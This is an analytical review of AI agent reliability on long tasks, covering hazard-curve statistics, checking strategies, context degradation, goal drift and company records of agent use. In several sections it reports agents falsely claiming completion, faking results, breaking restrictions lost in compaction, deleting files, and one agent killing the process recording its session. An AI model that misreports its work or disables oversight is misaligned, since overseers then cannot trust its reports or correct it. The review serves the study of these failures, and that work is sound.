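Suppose that half of all tasks suit an agent and half don't. Its hazard is constant within each task, with a half-life of 64 hours on suitable tasks and six hours on the others. It then completes 50% of 16-hour tasks and 33% of 40-hour tasks, almost exactly what the log-logistic curve gives. Across all tasks, the average chance that a run still going will fail in the next hour drops from 6% at the start to about 1% after 40 hours. The average drops, even though the risk within each run stays the same, because the agent fails early on most of the unsuitable tasks and almost all the runs that last are on suitable ones.

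Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards, provided that the tasks differ in difficulty in the right way. The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazard rises. If the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve, the slope of the overall curve only sets a minimum for *κ* within each task. With a slope of 0.8, the hazard within each task could fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulties, a Weibull fit to the results gave a *κ* of 0.53, lower than any value Hamilton found for leading models.

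Hamilton's estimates may therefore fit METR's curve well and still be no evidence of whether an agent becomes more dependable as it works. Testing agents on more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help, because the problem would remain even if researchers knew the curve exactly.

Researchers disagree about how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) used a model in which each task has its own difficulty and compared two 80% horizons. The first is the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. The second is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks, which is what matters to someone with an unfamiliar job. For one leading model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the first was about 110 minutes and the second about 5 minutes, compared with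 METR's own figure of 42 minutes.

METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects the spread, because they fit it to all the tasks at each length together. Moss conceded that he had misdescribed their method but doubted that it captures the spread properly. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty, which would make the spread look too large. This is plausible, because those estimates are rough. But competent analysts of nearly the same data still disagree by more than a factor of ten about the 80% horizon, and an 80% success rate is a modest standard for unsupervised work.

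### Running the same task twice

Zhao addresses this problem by using METR's repeated runs. If an agent's hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a 16-hour task requires surviving 32 hours of the same hazard, as does succeeding once at an equally hard 32-hour task. The probability of two successes at the shorter task therefore equals the probability of one success at the longer task at every level of difficulty, so the averages over any given mix of easy and hard tasks are also equal.

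If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of the 32-hour run is more dangerous than a fresh 16-hour run, so two short runs are the better bet. If the hazard falls, the single long run is. The table shows this for three agents that have exactly the same overall curve, with a slope of 0.8 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

| Hazard within each task | One run at a 16-hour task succeeds | Two runs both succeed | Task length at which one run succeeds equally often |
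|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (*κ* = 0.8) | 50% | 33% | 38 hours |
| Constant (*κ* = 1) | 50% | 36% | 32 hours |
| Rises (*κ* = 2) | 50% | 43% | 23 hours |

It takes two runs per task to distinguish these agents. The distinction depends on whether the length in the last column is more or less than twice the original length.

Nguyen and Fithian found that the outcomes of repeated runs in METR's data agree far more often than they would if the runs were independent and had the fitted success rates. By Zhao's reasoning, strong agreement suggests a constant or rising hazard. Zhao analysed two releases of the data, from before and after METR enlarged its suite, and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, there was evidence of a rising hazard for all five leading models. GPT-5 succeeded in both of two runs at a task about as often as it succeeded in a single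 run at a task 1.2 times as long (95% interval roughly 1.1 to 1.4). Under a constant hazard, the second task would be twice as long.

Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who used the same data to estimate the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. This length was shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4, compared with the factor of 4 that a constant hazard would give. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would therefore have a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four on tasks of about seven hours.

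The newer release gives weaker support. In one version of the analysis, Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, because runs launched together may fail together, for instance when a server goes down. Only five of the ten leading models had enough such runs, and the results for three of those five excluded a constant hazard. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing, and left out those whose times an expert had estimated, no leading model's result excluded a constant hazard.

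The finding also rests on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Two runs at the same task must be independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. If they share another cause of failure, they will have the same outcome more often, and the hazard will seem to rise. The spread of difficulty must be the same among long tasks as among short ones, and the decision to rerun a task must not depend on how hard it turned out to be. Zhao also assumes that the overall curve is log-logistic.

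Even if all of that holds, using these statistics to infer what happens during a run also requires assuming that a 40-hour task is like a 16-hour task that goes on for longer. If long tasks are instead harder from the start, say because the code is more tangled, success will drop faster than a constant hazard predicts even though the agent's failure rate doesn't rise as it works. Researchers can tell whether the tasks are harder or the failure rate rises during a run only by varying the length of a single task.

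The paper is recent and has one author, Zhao, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code. Its central argument, about two short runs and one long one, is easy to check by hand. The data analysis is more fragile, and someone else should repeat it. For now, the paper gives good support for its conclusion that METR's curve is no evidence that agents become safer as they work. Its further conclusion that the hazard rises is a reasonable suspicion about five models that are no longer the strongest.

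### What checking can do

A 40-hour job is unsafe for an agent with a 16-hour horizon under all of these curves. But the curves all describe an agent that nobody corrects, and correction greatly changes the probability of failure.

Suppose that the harness splits the job into 40 segments of one hour each. With a constant hazard, the agent fails in 4.2% of them. After each segment a check, such as a test suite, catches 90% of the failures and passes all correct work. The agent redoes any segment that the check rejects, as often as necessary. The chance that a segment is correct once it has passed is

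0.958 / (0.958 + 0.1 × 0.042) = 0.9956

and the chance that all 40 are correct is 0.9956⁴⁰, or 84%. Without the check it was 18%. The repeated segments add only about 4% to the work.

Only a tenth of the failures now get through, so the check has roughly the same effect as a tenfold increase in the agent's horizon. An agent with a 160-hour horizon would also complete the job 84% of the time without the check. If horizons double every 3.6 months, AI models would take about a year to improve that much. To reach 99% on the whole job, the check would have to catch 99.4% of failures.

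The same check is much less useful when it is run only at the end. If the agent works through all 40 hours and starts over whenever the check rejects the result, 68% of the jobs that pass are correct. A job takes nearly four attempts on average to pass, because most attempts contain a failure.

This is also where the dispute about the hazard matters in practice. If every segment is like the start of a new task, splitting the job means going through the opening hour 40 times. Whether that helps depends on how dangerous the opening hour is:

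| Hazard during a task | One unbroken 40-hour run | 40 fresh one-hour runs, no check | 40 fresh one-hour runs, with check and redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (*κ* = 0.6) | 30% | 0.5% | 57% |
| Constant | 18% | 18% | 84% |
| Rises (*κ* = 2) | 1% | 90% | 99% |

Frequent restarts alone would save the job if the hazard rises during a run, but they would ruin it if the hazard falls, unless something checked the work. Real segments lie somewhere between these cases because a restarted agent inherits files and notes from the last one and is not really beginning a new task. In this table, checking every segment beats an unbroken run whether the hazard rises or falls, so a company can adopt checks before that question is settled.

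### When the agent fails again, or the check does

METR's data suggest that an agent that has just failed a segment is more likely than usual to fail it again, which the 84% does not account for. For example, an agent that misunderstood a file format will probably misunderstand it again when it retries. Nguyen and Fithian included a separate term for this tendency in their most detailed model, because an agent's runs at the same task have more similar results than the task's difficulty explains.

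If a repeated attempt fails half the time, success on the whole job falls from 84% to 73%, still well above 18%. If it fails 90% of the time, success falls to 41%. If the agent can't do certain segments at all, success is back to 18%, and redoing the work does harm because each wrong attempt has a 10% chance of passing the check. The chance that at least one has passed is 41% after five wrong attempts and 65% after ten, and if attempts are unlimited, one will eventually pass.

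The remedy is to limit the number of attempts and then call a person. If retries never work, which is the worst case, and the harness stops the job at the first failure it catches, the agent finishes correctly 18% of the time, hands over a faulty job as finished 3% of the time, and stops to ask for help the other 79%. That is a poor record for an unattended agent, but without the check it would have delivered faulty work 82% of the time.

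The other assumption, that the check catches 90% of failures, is optimistic if the check is much like the agent's own testing. Agents on METR's tasks can already run their code and fix what breaks, so the 4.2% of hours that end in failure are mostly cases where the agent's own testing found nothing wrong. A second model given the same instructions may misread them in the same way. Some failures also involve more than one segment, such as when two modules each pass their tests but store dates differently.

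It is easy to make a check better at catching the kinds of failure it can detect, but the kinds it cannot detect limit how often the job succeeds. If the check cannot detect a fraction *b* of failures, the job succeeds about 2^(−40*b*/16) of the time, however often the check runs. That is 84% when *b* is one tenth and 42% when *b* is one half. The tests could not detect the rounding error in the billing job. A reviewer who had read the engineer's remark could have caught it, even if that reviewer was worse than the test suite at finding ordinary bugs.

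## Experiments that lengthen the task

METR's data do not settle whether agents become less reliable as they work. Researchers have also studied this question by experiment. Some gave the same agents tasks of several lengths and measured how quickly the success rate fell as the tasks got longer. Others lengthened a task made up only of easy steps and changed one thing at a time, such as the number of mistakes already in the transcript.

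### Success at four task lengths

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four equal groups by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes (short), 5 to 30 minutes (medium), 30 minutes to two hours (long), and two hours or more (very long). Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long.

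Khanal and colleagues describe this decay as faster than compounding. They count a medium task as two short ones in a row and a long task as four, so a model that completes short tasks with probability *p* should complete medium ones with probability *p*² and long ones with probability *p*⁴. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have completed 33% of long ones, but it completed 22%. Based on its short-task results, Mistral Nemo should have completed 29% of medium tasks, but it completed 12%.

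They work out the comparison for only those two models. The same calculation for long tasks gives a different picture when it covers all ten:

| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, actual | Very long tasks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 74% | 85% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 81% | 79% | 67% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 30% | 63% | 56% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 33% | 22% | 34% |
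| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| Average of all ten | 76% | 46% | 51% | 52% |

Eight of the ten models beat their predictions on long tasks. On medium tasks, the average result was 60%, slightly below the average prediction of 62%. The multiplier of four also favors the claim, because long tasks take a person at least six times as long as short ones, and a larger multiplier would lower every prediction.

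The flat success rate from long to very long tasks is even harder to reconcile with the claim. Compounding predicts a drop there, whatever the error rate. If a very long task counts as eight short ones, the average predicted success rate is 29%, but the models succeeded 52% of the time. Partial-credit scores suggest that, for much of this benchmark, tasks that take people longer did not require more steps from the agent. The scores kept falling in software engineering, from 0.57 on long tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but rose slightly in the other two fields. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person the same time.

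Khanal and colleagues attribute the decay to errors that cluster in the same runs, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But clustering leaves more runs with no errors, so it would make long tasks succeed more often than the formula predicts. A simpler explanation that fits their data is that the longer tasks were harder from the start. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed even the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones.

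### Collapse within sixteen steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varies length more cleanly, using artificial tasks that can have any number of steps. In the task most like an agent's work, the model follows a hidden chain of nodes and can discover each node only by inspecting the one before. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two steps. At sixteen steps, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 27% of the time, GPT-4o mini 7% and Claude 3 Haiku never.

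None of the nine models dates from 2026, and the three commercial ones are small, cheap versions. The best score at sixteen steps was 33%, from Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, which had scored only 7% at four steps. All the success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 attempts, too few to rank the models. Of the study's 10,664 runs, 21% contained an output that the harness couldn't read as a valid action, so part of the collapse was a formatting problem. The sixteen-step result applies to older models in a bare harness, whereas agents now routinely make hundreds of tool calls in one job.

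Mittal's projections for longer tasks are not usable. He predicts 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%.

He also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. A constant hazard could equally explain the drop, because agents in his tasks rarely recovered after a first error, so the share of runs that had already gone wrong grew with every step.

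### Earlier mistakes in the transcript

A low score late in a run can mean that the model is making new mistakes or carrying an old one forward. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that separates the two. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number, and asked for a running total. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

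Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models are trained to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

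Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reasoning models are trained with rewards for correct answers, or because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the transcript, so they treat each turn separately. Deleting earlier turns helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

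Some mistakes persist because nothing in the current step reveals them. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model wrote a running count, copied a code, added two numbers and flagged any code it had seen before. At about step 100, Serval added 10 to the latest count in the transcript. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. These reminders came from a program that had the correct count, whereas an agent's own notes might have recorded the wrong one.

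Both experiments used models from 2025. The narrow effect that Sinha and colleagues measured probably matters less now, because reasoning removed it. A broader version still appears in realistic work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that adopt a false assumption early, such as that a nonexistent software function exists, and then treat later outputs as confirmation. This finding comes from classifying failures, without an experiment to isolate their cause, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem is due to length.

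Outside checks help even when the agent never notices its mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents overlooked their own error in their reasoning in 76% of cases. They still solved 72% of the tasks because a failing test or an error message exposed the mistake.

### Long contexts

The loss of accuracy with an error-free history is long-context degradation, in which a model uses information less well as its prompt gets longer. It starts well before the context window is full. In Serval's ledger, the prompt never exceeded 24,401 tokens of a 40,960-token window. Without interference, the model never lost count and its arithmetic was roughly stable, but it became much worse at recognizing repeated codes. Across the 20 runs, it made 8 such errors in the first 200 steps and 71 in the next 200. Some of the increase comes from the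 test's design, because a code can reappear after a gap of 300 steps only late in the run. But in 39 of the later errors, the model flagged a new code as old, which it did only once in the first 200 steps.

Irrelevant text damaged a different skill, keeping count. When Serval put a block of unrelated prose and invented codes before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, but its arithmetic showed no clear change. With an exact reminder of the count before each message, the model never lost count.

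Other reminders backfired. A list of the codes already seen reduced errors on repeated codes but made the model lose count in every run. Repeating all the rules before each record led to errors on repeated codes within 25 steps in all eight runs. A reminder that helps with one part of a task can disrupt another, at least in a small model without reasoning.

Letting agents write their own notes has also had mixed results. In the second harness that Khanal and colleagues tested, the agent could save notes, which the harness then added to every prompt. No model improved on tasks of half an hour or more, and Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. These runs had at most 70 steps, so the transcript probably still contained most of what the notes recorded, and writing the notes used up steps. The result is weak evidence about runs too long for the context window, where notes may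 be the agent's only record of its earlier work.

Shortening the context can help or hurt, depending on what it removes. In Mittal's experiment, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the model kept its full history and by 50% when it had only recent turns and a carried-over state. He concludes that the added steps, not the longer context, lower the odds of success. But shortening the context also removed the model's own earlier work, which the model may have needed.

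*Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a vendor's test of its own product, had the opposite result. On 100 software tasks, compaction raised a reasoning model's success rate in long sessions by 12.3 percentage points. The evidence is weak (*p* = 0.043), and the gain disappeared under a tight time limit. The two results are compatible if a good summary removes clutter and keeps the state of the work. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems already compact well before the context window is full, to avoid long-context degradation.

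This problem affects larger models less. The largest that Sinha and colleagues tested were nearly perfect after 100 turns of clean history, and within the Qwen3 family the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models missed fewer repeated codes than the 8-billion one. In a test relevant to current systems, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) forced models with million-token windows to compact at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and their benchmark scores barely changed. Either the models gained little from the longer context, or the summaries kept what the benchmarks required.

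### Instructions lost along the way

Benchmark scores can stay the same while a summary drops something the user cares about. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* also examined coding sessions with real users, in which compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than specifications of what to build. This makes sense because a half-built feature leaves traces in the code, while an instruction not to touch something, like the remark about rounding in the billing job, may exist only in the conversation. On a programming benchmark, more rules disappeared as compactions accumulated.

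*The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared agents that had the full context, a summary that kept the user's restrictions, or a summary that omitted them, with the same task and opportunity to overstep in each condition. Agents never broke the restrictions in the first two conditions but did so in 87% of runs in the third. Because the experimenters omitted the restrictions on purpose, the 87% measures how often agents break restrictions that have been lost, not how often ordinary compaction leads to violations. The lack of violations in the second condition matters more for design, because it suggests that compaction is safe in this respect if the summary keeps the restrictions.

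One remedy is to store the user's instructions separately from the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested what happens to instructions such as "Don't act until I tell you to", using 750 test cases for each compaction method. It proposes a separate program that extracts these instructions and keeps them outside the summary. An instruction file also keeps rules outside the summary, but only those the user remembered to write there. A fresh restart helps here only if the handoff includes the rules.

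A rule can also lose its effect while it is still in the context. Gamage (2026) found that models follow prohibitions less and less as a conversation grows. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this problem from compaction deleting rules. A larger context window postpones the deletions but does not reduce the decline in compliance.

The best evidence that recent models have this problem comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and in July it reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Training to improve this produced a model that stayed aligned for longer, which suggests that the weakness is not a fixed property of language models. OpenAI gives no figures, and it doesn't say whether compaction had removed the instructions or they were still in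 the model's context.

### Goal drift

An agent can gradually stop following instructions it still has. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this goal drift in a simulated investment firm. The agent received one goal, to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. It traded for 30 simulated quarters while news articles and emails pushed it towards the other goal without telling it to switch. The experimenters ran four models with 20 random variations of the simulation.

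The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. When the goal was profit and was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was to cut emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Calling the goal the agent's "one and only" in a more forceful instruction significantly reduced drift in every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version of the test.

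Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any of them. GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, still drifted.

The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, with its transcript in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Models with reasoning did better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal and then failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In a longer version, where the agent had to change goals after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did.

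Much of this drift is milder than the term implies. In the longer version, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. They were slow to undo earlier decisions but had not really adopted a different goal. Drift was weaker in a second simulation, where agents prioritized emergency room patients, and most models recovered even after inheriting a bad transcript. The trading test used only ten runs per condition and the hospital test five.

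An agent that takes over with the whole transcript can inherit the previous agent's drift, so replacing a weak model with a stronger one may not correct it. Handing over the goal, the rules and the current files instead of the transcript would avoid much of this problem, although someone must still check that nothing important is missing. Menon and colleagues did not test that remedy or any model released in 2026.

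Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran a much larger but less relevant test, with 84,540 runs. They modeled it on the marshmallow test for children and told models to wait up to 20 steps for a larger reward. In about one run in six, the model took the small reward early. More than a third of those failures came at the start, before the model's behavior could have drifted. Many prompts told the model to play a child or to crave the marshmallow, so models that gave in may have been playing the role they were given.

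### Unfinished work reported as finished

Agents also claim success that they haven't achieved. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly declare when they are done falsely claimed completion in 76% of their failures. Reasoning didn't prevent these false claims. On a second benchmark, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate, 79%, and it argued in its written reasoning that the task was finished but didn't check whether it was.

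Agents can overclaim even when a task isn't long. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents looked around briefly and claimed to have finished. But long work may strengthen the incentive to overclaim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training rewards the appearance of completion. A model can do an easy task and report it with little effort, but as the work becomes harder or more tedious, a false claim of completion saves more effort. This explanation remains a hypothesis, though the study does establish that frontier agents in 2026 oversell incomplete work.

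Some false reports come from agents misjudging how much work remains. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), most failures were timeouts, but in 124 runs the agent stopped on its own before its time ran out. When they stopped early, Kimi K2.7 Code had earned an average of only 51% of the available credit and MiniMax M3 had earned 42%.

A report can also mislead even if every statement in it is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 (69%) of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the work to the main project, and the request it was meant to update used a contributor's separate copy. A bigger test suite would not have caught this mistake, because the code was fine.

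The most promising remedy is an outside check that examines the work itself. In the AppWorld study, AI judges took confident closing messages as evidence of success, so a second model that reads only the agent's report is a weak safeguard. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that agents fake results most often in open-ended, scientific tasks with no automatic check. It also found that some tasks passed their checks even though the agent had done damage. Late in long runs, as the context filled up, some agents deleted files or freed resources to keep going, and one killed the process that was recording its session.

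### A simulated business that falls apart

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, tests an agent on running a simulated vending machine. The agent orders products by email and has a sub-agent stock the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it treated an order as delivered before the goods had arrived, and the attempt to stock the machine failed.

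The model began to write as if there were an emergency instead of checking the delivery. By message 190 of 1,076, it was searching the web for executives to contact. At message 245, it announced that the business was closing because of "complete system failure". The simulation had no way to close the business and continued as before. At message 311, the model sent an email complaining of unauthorized fees after the closure. The original error was trivial, and checking the delivery status would probably have corrected it.

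Khanal and colleagues tried to count such meltdowns automatically by looking for stretches in which an agent's choice of tools becomes disorderly. On very long tasks, they flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, though these models were among the best performers. They suggest that capable models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes break down. Another possible explanation is that the measure is poor. In effect, it flags any agent that uses at least four different tools in five consecutive calls, which might happen in sensible work. It would also miss an agent that repeats the same call forever. Their proposal to restart an agent when it is flagged is untested.

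Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, extends the simulation to a year, and in its Arena version, several agents compete. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, covers several sites and tracks how performance changes over time. It notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A 2026 model's profit at the end of a simulated year doesn't show how often it came close to ruin or whether it would recover from a false belief about a delivery. The 2025 transcript is evidence that one small error can derail a long run, but it doesn't show how often this happens now.

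### From hours to a week

Most of these experiments last minutes or hours. Khanal and colleagues stopped agents after at most 70 steps, Sinha and colleagues planted errors in histories of 100 turns, and Serval's ledger had 400 records. The invented billing job, by comparison, took about 6,000 tool calls over five days. Simulating a year is no substitute for running an agent for days, because simulated days pass as quickly as the agent acts.

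Extending the measured trends to that length can give almost any answer, depending on how the error rate changes. In the second half of Serval's runs, the model made errors on repeated codes in about 1.8% of steps. If that rate stayed the same, a run of 6,000 steps would contain about 107 of these errors. If it instead kept growing ninefold every 200 steps, as it did between the two halves, the model would be wrong at every step before it reached step 800. Larger models and reasoning would lower both error estimates by an unknown amount, and a harness with compaction and tests would change the process altogether.

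Experiments this short also can't show what is lost the twentieth time an agent's context is compacted, or whether one agent's false report misleads the next agent. OpenAI's internal runs come much closer to a week of unattended work, but the company has published no error rates for them.

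## Company records of unsupervised work

AI companies also give agents real jobs and log how they turn out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published some of these records in 2026. The tasks are messier than benchmark tasks because nobody wrote them to be scored. However, the companies chose what to count, and AI models did much of the judging.

### Success rates at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI estimated how often coding agents complete the tasks its research staff give them. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate varied even more by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's main examples with two from a Russian summary, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

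| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

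Monitoring a training run can keep an agent busy all night, although a person would only check it occasionally. The 79% is therefore encouraging for work that takes many hours to run, but it is a poor guide to work that takes a long time because there is a lot to build. For work like the invented billing job, the rates between 25% and 43% are more relevant.

OpenAI described its method in September, when it published an earlier set of success rates. The tasks came from everyday use by its research organization, which includes infrastructure engineers and managers as well as researchers. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, but only where it could find a "ground truth outcome". OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It also left out any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The human times are estimates.

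Leaving out uncertain outcomes could greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose the classifier can determine the outcome of only half the tasks, and 46% of those succeeded. The true rate could be anywhere from 23%, if all the rest failed, to 73%, if they all succeeded. The published rates may be too high, because tasks with a clear outcome are probably also easier to check automatically, and agents do best on that kind of work.

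The successes in the September figures included tasks in which people had intervened. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had updated its method by November, when it described agents as completing tasks "on their own", so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), so some of the rise in the success rate since March may not come from better agents. For example, if half of the tasks are monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and half are inference code, with a 25% success rate, the overall rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 70% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 63% without any change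 in the agents. Technical help and monitoring, which have the highest success rates in the table, were among the uses that grew notably between January and August. But staff were also delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower the overall rate.

OpenAI's staff handed over more and more work even though agents failed at over half of these tasks. In October, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. That is about 46 hours a day, which could be two agents running almost nonstop or about 90 half-hour jobs, so the total doesn't measure how long individual runs lasted. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over a tenth had at least 16.

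An unreliable agent can still be worth using when someone rejects its failures. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred help from OpenAI's newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Researchers also described some of the agents' output as "AI slop" that needs close review. TechRadar reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take considerable human effort to correct. If the classifier missed such mistakes, it counted some failures as successes.

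### Google's figures

Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that agents are automating parts of AI research while people remain involved. It finds no significant speedup in research as a whole.

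Shortly before the release, unnamed insiders had said much the same about coding in Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*. They said that Gemini 4 did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it for real work. Google disputed this, and another employee denied that the model struggled with messy coding tasks. A nine-minute horizon fits the insiders' account, but OpenAI's records show a similar gap, so the problem is probably not unique to Gemini.

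Google says its teams have since seen a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, spend days investigating and fixing bugs in large codebases (Help Net Security, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing security flaws*, 2026). This is closer to a week of unattended work than the work measured by any of the success rates, but the observation doesn't include how often the agents were right. Google also reports that during coding work with its teams, alerts about serious behavior that conflicted with instructions fell by almost 80%, though a relative drop doesn't show how common such behavior still is.

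### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic has published more about how people supervise agents than about how often the agents succeed. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures turns in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, whether it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. One run can contain many turns.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so users' habits and product improvements probably contributed, along with better models.

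Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. How long an agent works per turn is weak evidence, because it can work for 45 minutes and get everything wrong. Anthropic's data on its own staff is better evidence. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't claim these results extend beyond programming.

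Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to people watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. This makes sense, since someone who approves each action individually has little need to interrupt.

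Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The people who remain after 750 sessions are also not typical of everyone who tried the product, and some may have favored automatic approval from the start. Even if Anthropic is right, its users were mostly supervising turns of less than a minute, and it is much harder to watch an agent and step in when it works through the night.

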